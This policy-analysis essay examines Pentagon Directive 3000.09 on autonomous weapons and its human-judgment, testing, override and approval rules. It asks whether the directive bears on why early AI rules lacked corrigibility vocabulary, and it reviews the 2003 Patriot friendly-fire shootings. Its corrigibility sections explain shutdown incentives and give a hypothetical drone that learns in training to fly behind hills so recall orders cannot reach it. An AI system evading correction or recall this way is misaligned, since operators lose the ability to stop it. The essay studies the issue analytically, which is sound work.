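# Pentagon Directive 3000.09 as the closest pre-2020 rule on controlling autonomous agents

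## The directive, corrigibility, and the explanation being tested

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's internal policy on weapons that use sensors and software to find and attack targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it on 21 November 2012. The text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), runs to fifteen pages, glossary included. No country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons before, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, which the advocacy group wrote in the months after the signing. (Two days before Carter signed, the group and a Harvard Law School clinic had published a report calling for a ban on such weapons.)

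Researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under control use the word corrigibility for a machine's readiness to let its operators correct it or switch it off. Early AI rules do not use this vocabulary, and neither does Directive 3000.09, which governs machines that pick targets and fire on them. The directive therefore counts against one explanation for why the vocabulary is missing, which is that early rules governed products, data and decisions, so the people drafting them had no machine in view that might act on its own, let alone resist an order to stop.

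### What kind of rule it is

A Pentagon directive is an instruction from the department's leadership to the rest of it. The Department of Defense's drafting guide, *DoDD Standards*, reserves directives for subjects that need direct oversight by the secretary or deputy secretary, and limits them to setting policy, assigning responsibilities and delegating authority. Directive 3000.09 therefore binds the department, but it is not a statute passed by Congress. A deputy secretary can replace it, as Kathleen Hicks did when she approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). President Trump ordered a further rewrite in a memorandum of 5 June 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

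The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress, lists three statutes related to the directive. They require the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, report every year through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed, and tell Congress about waivers. These laws let Congress monitor the policy but leave its content to the Pentagon.

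The directive applies throughout the department, including the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defense agencies, and covers a weapon from design and testing through to use in the field. It does not cover the CIA, as Human Rights Watch pointed out, although the agency had played an active part in drone strikes. It also excludes mines, unarmed drones, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and systems for cyberspace operations. The cyberspace exclusion matters here because a program that moves through computer networks is arguably closer to what AI researchers mean by an agent than a missile is.

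US policy does not ban "killer robots", though some news reports have treated it as a ban. The 2012 text lists certain uses that can go through the department's ordinary approval process. Any other use needs the approval of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. Human Rights Watch called the result "in effect a moratorium", since the ordinary process did not cover fully autonomous weapons that use lethal force. That is a fair account of the default in 2012, but no clause stopped the three officials from approving such weapons, so the Congressional Research Service is more accurate when it states that US policy "does not prohibit" them.

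### Three classes of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target, meaning who decides to attack a particular thing or group of things. An engagement is the attack, from the decision to use force to the effect of that force.

A weapon system is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. The standard example is the "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself after launch. A semi-autonomous system can search for possible targets, track them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time the shot, as long as a person chooses what to attack. Some homing munitions lock on only after launch, so the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that they will find only what the operator chose. Such a missile could therefore hit something that nobody selected and still be semi-autonomous,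 because the definition depends on what the users intend.

A human-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, is an example. Human Rights Watch named it as comparable to this class, though the group preferred to call such weapons "automatic" because they run through programmed steps in a structured setting. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) reported in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* that many nations already used supervised defences to protect ships, vehicles and bases, where several threats arriving at once could overwhelm the defenders.

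The third class, the autonomous weapon system, is the broadest. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. This includes the supervised weapons, although the three names suggest separate levels. An unsupervised example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and attack radar emitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes it as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

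That casts doubt on Human Rights Watch's claim, made two decades after Harpy appeared, that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist". The group probably meant machines that move freely in unstructured surroundings. The Pentagon's test is only whether a person picks the target, so a fairly simple machine can count as autonomous.

The same hardware can fall into different classes depending on how people use it. Anduril, a US defense company, sells a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission alone. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each target, so in practice, as Just Security notes, users run it as a semi-autonomous weapon. A separate Just Security article describes this command relationship between human and machine as only one of three dimensions of autonomy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the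 directive's categories rest mainly on the operator's role rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. The Pentagon's term "autonomous" therefore describes how people and machine divide the work. It doesn't indicate how much the machine plans or learns, or whether it has anything that could be called a goal.

### Corrigibility in plain terms

Suppose a homeowner hires a painter and phones halfway through the job to say stop. A corrigible painter stops painting. Another painter might see who is calling and not answer, rush through the last wall before answering, or persuade the owner to wait until the paint has dried. This painter need not be malicious, because wanting to finish the job is enough reason to avoid being told to stop.

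A corrigible agent cooperates with its operators' attempts to correct, modify or shut it down, and does not resist or manipulate them. AI researchers worry about corrigibility because an agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can do nothing more to achieve the goal once it is off. This is one form of shutdown incentive, and it comes from the goal itself, not from a fear of death or a survival instinct. Writing an objective that removes the incentive without creating new problems is a hard technical question with its own formal theory.

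The term "corrigible" is useful only for a machine that could, at least in principle, take account of a person reaching for its off switch and act on that. A lawnmower has an off switch, but nothing in it could lead it to interfere with the switch, so the switch alone does not make it corrigible in any interesting sense.

### The explanation and how the directive tests it

A rule's regulated object is the thing its duties apply to. In a privacy law this is personal data, in a product-safety law it is a product for sale, and in an anti-discrimination law it is often a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The regulated-object explanation holds that early AI rules left out corrigibility because the objects they regulated were not agents. A dataset or a credit score cannot resist correction or hide from an auditor, so someone drafting a rule about one has no reason to prohibit such behavior.

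Directive 3000.09 is a good test of whether having an agent to regulate tends to bring in the vocabulary of corrigibility, because it governs machines that act. Its drafters also had obvious reasons to think about stopping those machines. One of the directive's two stated purposes was to reduce failures that lead to unintended engagements, in which force damages people or objects that the operators did not mean to target.

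The explanation implies that a rule is more likely to use the vocabulary if it governs an agent than if it doesn't. If a single rule governs an agent without using the vocabulary, how much that should count against the explanation depends on how large a difference in probability its defender claims.

The absence of the vocabulary from the directive counts much more heavily against a bold version of the explanation than a modest one, as some illustrative figures show. Suppose a defender thinks a rule on agents would have included the vocabulary 80% of the time, while a sceptic thinks the regulated object makes no difference and the vocabulary had a 5% chance of appearing in any rule. Its absence then had a 20% chance on the defender's view and a 95% chance on the sceptic's, so the directive favours the sceptic by nearly five to one. If the defender claims only that regulating an agent raises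 the chance from 5% to 20%, the comparison is 95% against 80%, and the directive is only weak evidence against the explanation.

It helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. The word "corrigibility" is a poor test for the 2012 text because it entered AI research only after Carter signed the directive. An equivalent idea should also count, such as a clause on whether a weapon might evade or work around an order to stop, or on what its objective gives it reason to do. The explanation gains support if the directive contains such a clause, or if a later revision adds one as weapons become more like agents, while rules on ordinary products and data do not. It loses support if both the word and the idea are absent, and loses more if they stay absent after drafters could have known them. It also loses support if rules for objects that are not agents contain such clauses. A requirement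 for an off switch alone is not evidence for or against the explanation.

It also matters whether the explanation proposes a sufficient cause or a necessary one. A flat battery is sufficient to stop a car from starting, but it isn't necessary, because an empty fuel tank will do the same. Finding one car that won't start despite a good battery refutes the claim that only flat batteries stop cars from starting, but not the claim that flat batteries do.

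The same goes for rules. If the lack of an agent is necessary for the vocabulary's absence, then every rule that governs an agent must contain the vocabulary, and one counterexample would refute that. If the lack of an agent is only sufficient, the claim covers only rules with no agent in them. Directive 3000.09 governs an agent, so it could not refute this second claim, but a rule on products, data or decisions that contained the vocabulary would.

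Even if the absence of an agent was sufficient to keep the vocabulary out of a privacy law, that absence may explain little. A second obstacle could have kept the vocabulary out of every early rule, whatever the rule covered, in which case adding an agent to the privacy law would have changed nothing. The directive is useful evidence on this point because it shows what one group of officials wrote when they were regulating a machine that acts.

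Four other explanations could supply that second obstacle:

- The term did not yet exist in AI research when Carter signed the directive.
- The two communities, weapons officials and the researchers who worked on AI alignment, had little contact with each other.
- The weapons lacked the relevant kind of agency, because a machine can select a target without having a goal that shutdown would frustrate.
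- Existing engineering terms did the same work, so drafters had no gap for a new word to fill.

Several of these explanations could be true together, but they imply different outcomes. If the only obstacle was that the word "corrigibility" was not yet in use, it should appear in revisions of the directive made after it entered circulation. If the obstacle was a lack of contact between the two fields, the word should appear only after people or papers cross from one to the other, however old it is by then. If engineering terms already met the need, the word has no reason ever to appear, and a clause-by-clause comparison should find that the directive already covers what corrigibility requires.

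The rival explanation about agency differs from the others because a defender of the regulated-object explanation could adopt it. On this view, the directive never governed an agent in the relevant sense, despite the word "autonomous" in its title, so the case does not test the regulated-object explanation. Whether that defence works depends on what the weapons could do.

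## How the 2012 directive keeps weapons under human control

Most of the directive's controls apply before anyone fires the weapon. They cover its design and testing, and some weapons also need two rounds of approval by senior officials.

### Human judgment as a design requirement

Under the directive's central requirement, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Defense did not define this phrase. The directive's glossary defines "operator" and "regression testing", but not human judgment or what makes a level of it appropriate.

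Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would meet the standard. The group accepted that a concrete definition was hard to write then, but thought the department would need one if it wanted increasingly autonomous weapons. The 2023 revision kept the standard's wording, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who will determine it.

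*Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US government paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, defends "appropriate" as a flexible term because the right amount of human judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within a single weapon. For example, a computer can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so less human involvement may be better for that task.

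The US paper also separates judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button each time the machine recommends a strike controls every shot but exercises very little judgment. Automating basic tasks, however, can give an operator more time to understand the wider situation. Sometimes a machine serves a person's intentions best by taking control away. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.

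This is a good reason not to fix one level of judgment for every weapon, but a weaker reason for giving no guidance at all. The department could have described what it expected for a ship's missile defence and for a drone that hunts vehicles, and left other cases open. The directive partly settles who decides. For weapons that need senior approval, the officials who approve them must confirm that the design allows appropriate judgment.

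Replacing "appropriate" with another adjective would not have helped much. Article 36 (2016), a British group that campaigns for "meaningful human control" over weapons, conceded that "meaningful" leaves open the same question as "appropriate" or "sufficient".

The human-judgment clause does not itself require a human "in the loop" when a weapon uses lethal force, although Human Rights Watch's 2013 review credited the directive with that basic requirement. The directive's default did work roughly that way for attacks on people, because other arrangements needed senior approval.

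Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, gives the example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* of a missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can then overrule. In Horowitz's view, the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch the missile supply the human judgment that the directive requires. The Congressional Research Service (2026) agrees that the clause on human judgment concerns decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Both were interpreting the 2023 text, but Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that the wording of this clause is the same in both versions.

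The clause covers what a design must make possible. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate the weapon to use it with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. A week after the directive came out, Gubrud (2012) noted in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that this division meant robots didn't have to apply the law of war, which critics were arguing they could never do, because that responsibility fell on commanders and operators.

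### Time limits, safeties and switches

A weapon must complete each engagement within the time that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must either end the engagement or seek input from an operator before continuing.

The US paper gives the example of a ceasefire, after which a target that was legitimate when a commander authorised the attack may be off limits by the time the weapon reaches it. Safety engineers had raised this problem before the directive, in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). They warned that a weapon without direct human control might strike a target that was no longer hostile, where a person could have recognised the change.

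Suppose a commander gives a weapon 30 minutes to find and attack a radar, and the radar stays silent. When the time runs out, the weapon must either request more time by radio or end the search. Nobody needs to notice a problem or send an order, so the rule offers some protection even when the operator is distracted or out of contact. But the rule sets no maximum time, so a commander can still choose a three-day search. The 2012 version also limited only the duration of an engagement, not its area.

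Designers must also include appropriate safeties, which prevent the weapon from firing until certain conditions hold; anti-tamper mechanisms, which make the weapon harder to alter; and information assurance, which protects its data and communications. These protections should be stronger when an unintended engagement or a hijacked weapon could do more harm.

The US paper's example is a safeguard against unauthorised people trying to fire the weapon. This fits the directive's fullest wording, which refers to loss of control "to unauthorized parties". The drafters were thinking of an enemy or intruder who takes over the weapon.

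The directive requires the interface to be easy for trained operators to understand, to give "traceable feedback on system status", and to provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. The glossary does not define traceable feedback, but the term presumably means that operators can tell what the weapon is doing and why.

These deactivation procedures are the directive's closest equivalent to a general off switch, but they may not be one. "System functions" could mean only an automatic firing mode, for instance, and not the whole weapon. The directive also does not specify when the procedures have to work, so a missile that its operator can disarm on the launcher but cannot recall in flight would seem to comply.

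### The power to stop an attack

The directive requires only human-supervised autonomous weapons to have an override that works during an attack, and that override must work even when the weapon has failed. For unsupervised weapons, it sets tighter limits on use instead.

A supervised weapon acts without waiting for a person, as the Washington think tank CNAS noted in its *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Supervision therefore depends on the operator having enough time to spot a mistake and react.

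A hypothetical example shows how little time an operator may have to veto a launch. A ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, approaching at 300 metres per second, so it will arrive in 50 seconds. The ship's defence system takes 10 seconds to classify the missile as a threat. Its interceptor must launch at least 20 seconds before impact, which means within 30 seconds of detection. That leaves the operator 20 seconds to veto the launch.

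The calculation is:

time to veto = (detection distance ÷ missile speed) − classification time − interceptor lead time

At 900 metres per second, the missile arrives in about 17 seconds. The operator can't veto the launch and the ship can't defend itself, because the interceptor would have had to leave about 3 seconds before the radar detected anything. An interceptor that could leave just 6 seconds before impact would let the ship defend itself, but the operator would still have less than a second to object. To give the operator the full 20 seconds with the original interceptor, the radar would have to detect the missile 45 km away.

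Large attacks also leave the operator little time for each decision. If ten of the slower missiles arrived together and the operator considered them one at a time, he or she would have two seconds for each. Yet very fast or very large attacks are the ones the directive allows supervised weapons to defend against without senior approval.

The directive sets no minimum time for a veto, so it is unclear whether a weapon that gives its operator less than a second counts as supervised. It might, if the operator could still stop a burst of fire after the first shots and so prevent unacceptable damage. Human Rights Watch was stricter, counting a weapon as fully autonomous if its human supervision was too limited to be effective. That test is closer to what matters in practice, though officials would still have to decide how many seconds are enough.

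### When the radio link fails

Jamming, distance or terrain can cut the link between a drone and its operator. If communications fail or degrade, the directive prohibits semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting and engaging any target that an authorised operator has not already selected.

Suppose a drone operator selects two trucks as targets and an enemy then jams the link. The drone may still attack those two trucks, but not a third that drives into view, even if it is the same model, unless the operator had selected the whole convoy as a group. Without this rule, jamming could in effect turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one that nobody had approved.

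The drone does not have to stop or fly home when the link fails. But the time limit still applies, and the drone cannot request an extension without a link, so it must end the engagement when time runs out.

The rule does not cover autonomous weapons, which don't need a communications link to select targets. Horowitz argues that these weapons are becoming critical because US forces may have to fight without reliable communications. The rule therefore has a large gap, since it leaves out the weapons most likely to operate out of contact.

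### Testing for behaviour that nobody expected

The directive requires verification and validation of every weapon it covers. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its purpose. Testers must also try the weapon in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", meaning enemies who change what they do in response.

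The tests must include analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" that arises in complex environments. Emergent behavior comes from how parts interact with each other and their surroundings, and it can occur even when each part works correctly. For example, two defensive guns might each correctly treat fast-moving objects as threats, and then start shooting at each other's shells.

It is hard to test for something that nobody has thought of. If, for example, 20 conditions such as rain, glare and jamming could each be present or absent, there would be about a million combinations. A team running ten trials a day would need nearly 290 years to try each one once. Simulation is much faster, but it can only include conditions that somebody thought to model.

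IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, concluded that normal testing "cannot possibly" cover every decision context an autonomous system could face, and that the field needs a different approach. Human Rights Watch doubted that testers could recreate a realistic battlefield, let alone an enemy who adapts. It also cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who observed that developers cannot control most of the causes of failure listed in the directive's glossary, such as jamming and decoys.

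Reaching Critical Will, which reports on disarmament talks, made a related objection to the 2018 US paper, warning against relying on engineering or programming to be infallible. This is somewhat unfair to the directive, which also relies on training, interfaces and tactics, and aims to minimise failures. But the directive states that these measures "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, which no programme of tests could guarantee. Scharre notes that the 2023 version refers only to "sufficient confidence".

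Pentagon safety engineers were still working on the problem nine years after the directive. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists safety challenges that are more specific than anything in the 2012 directive. They include the unpredictable behaviour of tightly coupled complex systems and "perverse instantiation", a term from writing on AI risk for a machine that achieves its goal in a way its makers never wanted.

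### Retesting after every change

The directive requires further testing after any change to a weapon that has completed its initial operational tests. This includes a regression test, which looks for new faults that a software update has introduced. Testers must check that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states and any changes to the weapon's state transition matrix.

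An operating state is what the weapon is doing at a given moment. The state transition matrix shows which states it can move to from each state. Suppose a weapon has four states. In Safe, it cannot fire. In Search, it looks for targets. In Track, it follows a target and waits for the operator's approval. In Fire, it shoots. A 1 in the table means the weapon can move from the state on the left to the state at the top, or stay in the same state if the two match. A 0 means it can't.

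| From / to | Safe | Search | Track | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only way into Fire from another state is through Track, where the operator has to approve. Suppose a programmer updates the software to make the weapon respond faster and accidentally changes the 0 for Search to Fire into a 1. The weapon can now go from Safe to Search to Fire without anyone's approval.

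Testers who examined each state separately could miss this change, because the weapon still searches properly in Search, shoots properly in Fire, and has no new states. But comparing the old and new matrices would show the changed entry at once. It would also show if an update had removed a route back to Safe.

The matrix does not show whether the weapon makes good decisions. If an update made the weapon more likely to mistake a bus for a tank, all 16 entries could stay the same. The directive partly addresses this by requiring testers to examine how the weapon behaves in each new or revised state. A change to the matrix itself leads to a new operational test of the whole weapon only if the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation orders one.

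This method suits weapons whose engineers can list all the states and know when they have changed the software. It's less clear how it would work for a weapon that keeps learning in the field. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as an example of what could change a system's operating state and so require new tests. Taken literally, that could mean retesting such a weapon constantly, or stopping it from learning once it has passed.

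### Who has to approve the weapon

Some weapons can go through the department's ordinary approval process, depending on how their users intend to use them:

- Semi-autonomous weapons can use any kind of force, lethal or non-lethal, provided that those on unmanned platforms follow the rule on lost communications.
- Human-supervised autonomous weapons can defend bases and vehicles that have people in them against very fast or very large attacks. They cannot select people as targets.
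- Autonomous weapons, supervised or not, can use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance by jamming a radar.

These uses were exempt from senior review, but the weapons still had to meet the design and testing rules. The defensive exemption required people to be on site. Scharre explains that someone could then shut the weapon down by hand if it malfunctioned. Putting the same weapon on an uncrewed ship would have required senior approval.

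Because the exemptions depend on how a weapon is used, the directive prohibits commanders from avoiding the review by using an exempt weapon for a new purpose. They must use weapons in line with their design, testing and approval, and need senior approval before using or modifying a weapon for anything outside the exempt uses.

Any other use needs approval at both stages from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check different things at each stage.

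| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it | The weapon, training and tactics have demonstrated it |
| Time limit | The weapon will finish in time, stop or seek input | No separate check |
| Safeties and security | The design addresses failures and loss of control | Sufficient protections are in place |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions |
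| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate and the interface is clear, with procedures to deactivate functions |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Neither list includes the power to stop the weapon during an attack. The three officials could therefore approve a lethal autonomous weapon that nobody can stop mid-attack, if they were satisfied that commanders and operators had exercised enough judgment beforehand.

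Gubrud thought that having separate guidelines for these weapons suggested that approval "would not be extraordinary". Human Rights Watch, which called the policy a moratorium in effect, evidently expected approval to be rarer. The directive lists conditions for approval but doesn't specify how readily the officials should grant it. There is also little public evidence from practice, since senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

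Scharre, who led the drafting, acknowledges that the review process also had practical gaps. The 2012 text did not define "formal development" or "fielding", or specify where to send a request for review. The ordinary acquisition process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed senior review, so a project could have missed it by accident.

Early work gets little senior scrutiny because the first senior review takes place at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B, when a programme moves beyond science and technology work, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. The directive's general rules still seem to cover at least some prototypes, since the 2012 text explicitly applies to design, development and testing. Horowitz writes that nothing in the directive regulates research, prototyping or experiments, which is true of the senior reviews but seems too broad for the directive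 as a whole.

### The waiver for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the requirements of the senior review "in cases of urgent military operational need". Human Rights Watch called this "a loophole within this loophole", because the senior review already allowed exceptions to the default limits on lethal autonomous weapons. The group also noted that the directive does not define urgent need, so the term could be interpreted broadly.

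A military has reason to want such a waiver, because a new enemy weapon may start killing soldiers long before a normal review could finish. Scharre reads the 2012 directive as requiring all three officials who would normally approve the weapon to request the waiver together, whereas under the 2023 version any one of them can request it. So the 2012 waiver could save time on checks, but an under secretary who opposed a weapon could still block it.

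The waiver's scope is less clear. Read literally, the 2012 waiver applies only to the requirements in the section on senior review. The general duties to test weapons and to design them for human judgment appear elsewhere in the directive, so they should still apply. Scharre, however, describes the waiver as an escape clause from the entire approval process, and Human Rights Watch warned that weapons could go ahead without certain testing and design safeguards. The practical difference between these readings may be small, because under a waiver the three officials would no longer have to confirm that anyone had carried out the testing and design duties.

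The deputy secretary cannot waive the legal review, but waiving other requirements may deprive lawyers of evidence they need for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* noted in 2016 that lawyers reviewing autonomous weapons must understand how reliably the weapons behave, and may need technical insight or even simulations to do so. If a project skips realistic testing to save time, its lawyers will have little evidence for judging whether the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians.

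## How much agency the regulated weapons had

A weapon could meet the Pentagon's definition of autonomous and still lack whatever properties make a machine hard to correct. If the weapons of 2012 lacked those properties, the regulated-object explanation could still hold despite the directive.

### Four grades of agency

Imagine a drone that hunts enemy radars. Its designers could give it any of four grades of agency:

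- Acting without further input. After launch, the drone dives at the first signal that matches a radar on its list.
- Choosing among options. The drone detects three radars and dives at the one with the highest priority.
- Planning or learning. The drone has an objective, such as keeping the radars in a valley out of action for two hours. It works out its own route and order of attack, or follows habits that it acquired in training.
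- Representing its own shutdown. When the drone compares plans, it takes into account that an operator might recall it and that a recall would leave some radars working.

Corrigibility isn't a problem for a drone that only acts alone or picks from a priority list, because nothing in the drone makes it avoid a recall. Its operator may still be unable to recall it, perhaps because it carries no radio receiver.

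Training can accidentally teach a drone to avoid recall orders. Suppose engineers train a drone in simulation and reward it for completing missions. Drones that fly behind hills complete more missions, because recall orders don't reach them there. The drone could then learn to fly behind hills even if it had no representation of a recall. A drone that does represent its own shutdown could reach the same behavior by reasoning, since a recall would stop it from achieving its objective.

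The British definition of an autonomous weapon requires something like planning. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, British doctrine reserves the term for a system that can understand what its commanders are trying to achieve and choose a course of action to bring it about. A weapon that follows fixed rules could therefore count as autonomous under the Pentagon directive but only as automated under British doctrine.

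According to SIPRI, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2012 that defining levels of autonomy was a waste of time and money because people supervise every system to some degree. This is a reasonable objection to scales that measure supervision, but it doesn't show that a system that plans is as easy to correct as one that only responds to a trigger.

### Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy

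*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US AI policy group ARI, lists Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Harpy among weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions. People set those conditions in advance.

The Phalanx gun fires if its radar detects a fast object heading for the ship and the object's speed and course fall within preset limits. It doesn't need to identify the object, and it doesn't learn from one attack to the next. Its agency is little more than the ability to act without further input.

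Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, has a radar that can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, with capacity for more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, says Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency". Both Aegis and Patriot have fully autonomous modes for defending against large missile attacks, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy*.

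In such a mode, a launch depends on rules the crew chose beforehand. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for combat-system manuals, calls these rules "doctrine" and requires manuals to explain how people enter them to adjust the system's automated reactions. It also covers matching threats to weapons. The system therefore chooses among options by following rules that people wrote.

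Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, has two modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with the system, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, it doesn't fire unless an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight.

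Patriot's computer recognises hostile missiles by comparing their flight profile and other features with criteria people programmed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). One feature is the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system built to stop a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, in more crowded skies, and Hawley calls its logic "brittle" because it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

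Corrigibility researchers worry that a resourceful machine might find an unexpected way round an operator's command. Brittleness is almost the opposite problem, because a brittle machine keeps applying a rule to cases that the rule doesn't fit.

Harpy looks the most like an agent, because it flies off alone to search for radars and destroys itself when it attacks one, though people write its targeting criteria in advance. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* compares it with HARM, a US missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. Harpy can stay in the air for over two and a half hours, so its operators only need a rough idea of where radars might be.

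CNAS points out that the two weapons could use the same sensor and targeting algorithm. In effect, a bigger fuel tank could move a weapon from the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class to its autonomous class without any change to its sensor or algorithm.

CNAS also warns that operators may be unable to recall a Harpy in flight. This is a serious gap in human control, but a radio link and an abort command would close it, because Harpy has no objective that would lead it to ignore the command.

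Guided missiles perhaps do a very simple kind of planning. A homing missile, for example, has an objective of a sort, because it predicts where its target will be and steers to reduce the distance by which it will miss. But its only options are ways of steering, and its calculations leave out the abort command and the people who might send it, so it is far from representing its own shutdown.

In 2017, five years after the directive, SIPRI found that machine learning in weapons was still experimental because it made their behaviour hard to predict (World Economic Forum, *Autonomous weapons are already here*, 2017).

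Nine years later, weapons still could not plan in the full sense. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no one has fielded a drone that can take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. The paper also describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine, so it seems to apply two different standards. Even by the looser standard, the weapons of 2012 fell well short of the agents that corrigibility researchers discuss.

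### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a weapon of this kind had ever resisted correction, the investigations of those incidents would have been a likely place to find evidence of it.

On 22 March, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. Patriot's criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they were based on those available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado also didn't answer the signal used to identify friendly aircraft (IFF), most likely because of a power failure that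 the cockpit didn't display.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The British investigators also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor. "Autonomous" here described the crew, which was working apart from its headquarters with some of its communications equipment still on the way from the United States. US Central Command, which ran the war, focused on the IFF failure in explaining the misidentification. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

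On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official findings. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each report made the other operators more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command's summary didn't explain what had fooled the operators.

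Hawley, who led the Army's later efforts to make Patriot crews more vigilant, gives a different account. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. With no Iraqi missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker found the jet.

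These accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch. Hawley's is the closest that any of the incidents comes to a machine defying its operators, since Patriot fired when the officer didn't want it to. Yet the mode setting is enough to explain the launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't terminated the engagement after the missile left, which assumes that an abort would have worked. (Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.)

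In the third incident, the pilot of a U.S. Air Force F-16 attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Nobody was hurt, according to the U.S. Army.

The Defense Science Board (2005) cautioned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes. It identified three general weaknesses: the IFF system performed very poorly, air-defence units shared too little information, and Patriot's "largely automatic" procedures suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq. In that campaign, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

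With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a tiny error rate was dangerous. If Patriot radars observed friendly aircraft two million times and mistook one in every million for a missile, the two false alarms could be enough to shoot down two aircraft. The board said there could have been millions of observations, so ordinary misclassification could account for the shootings.

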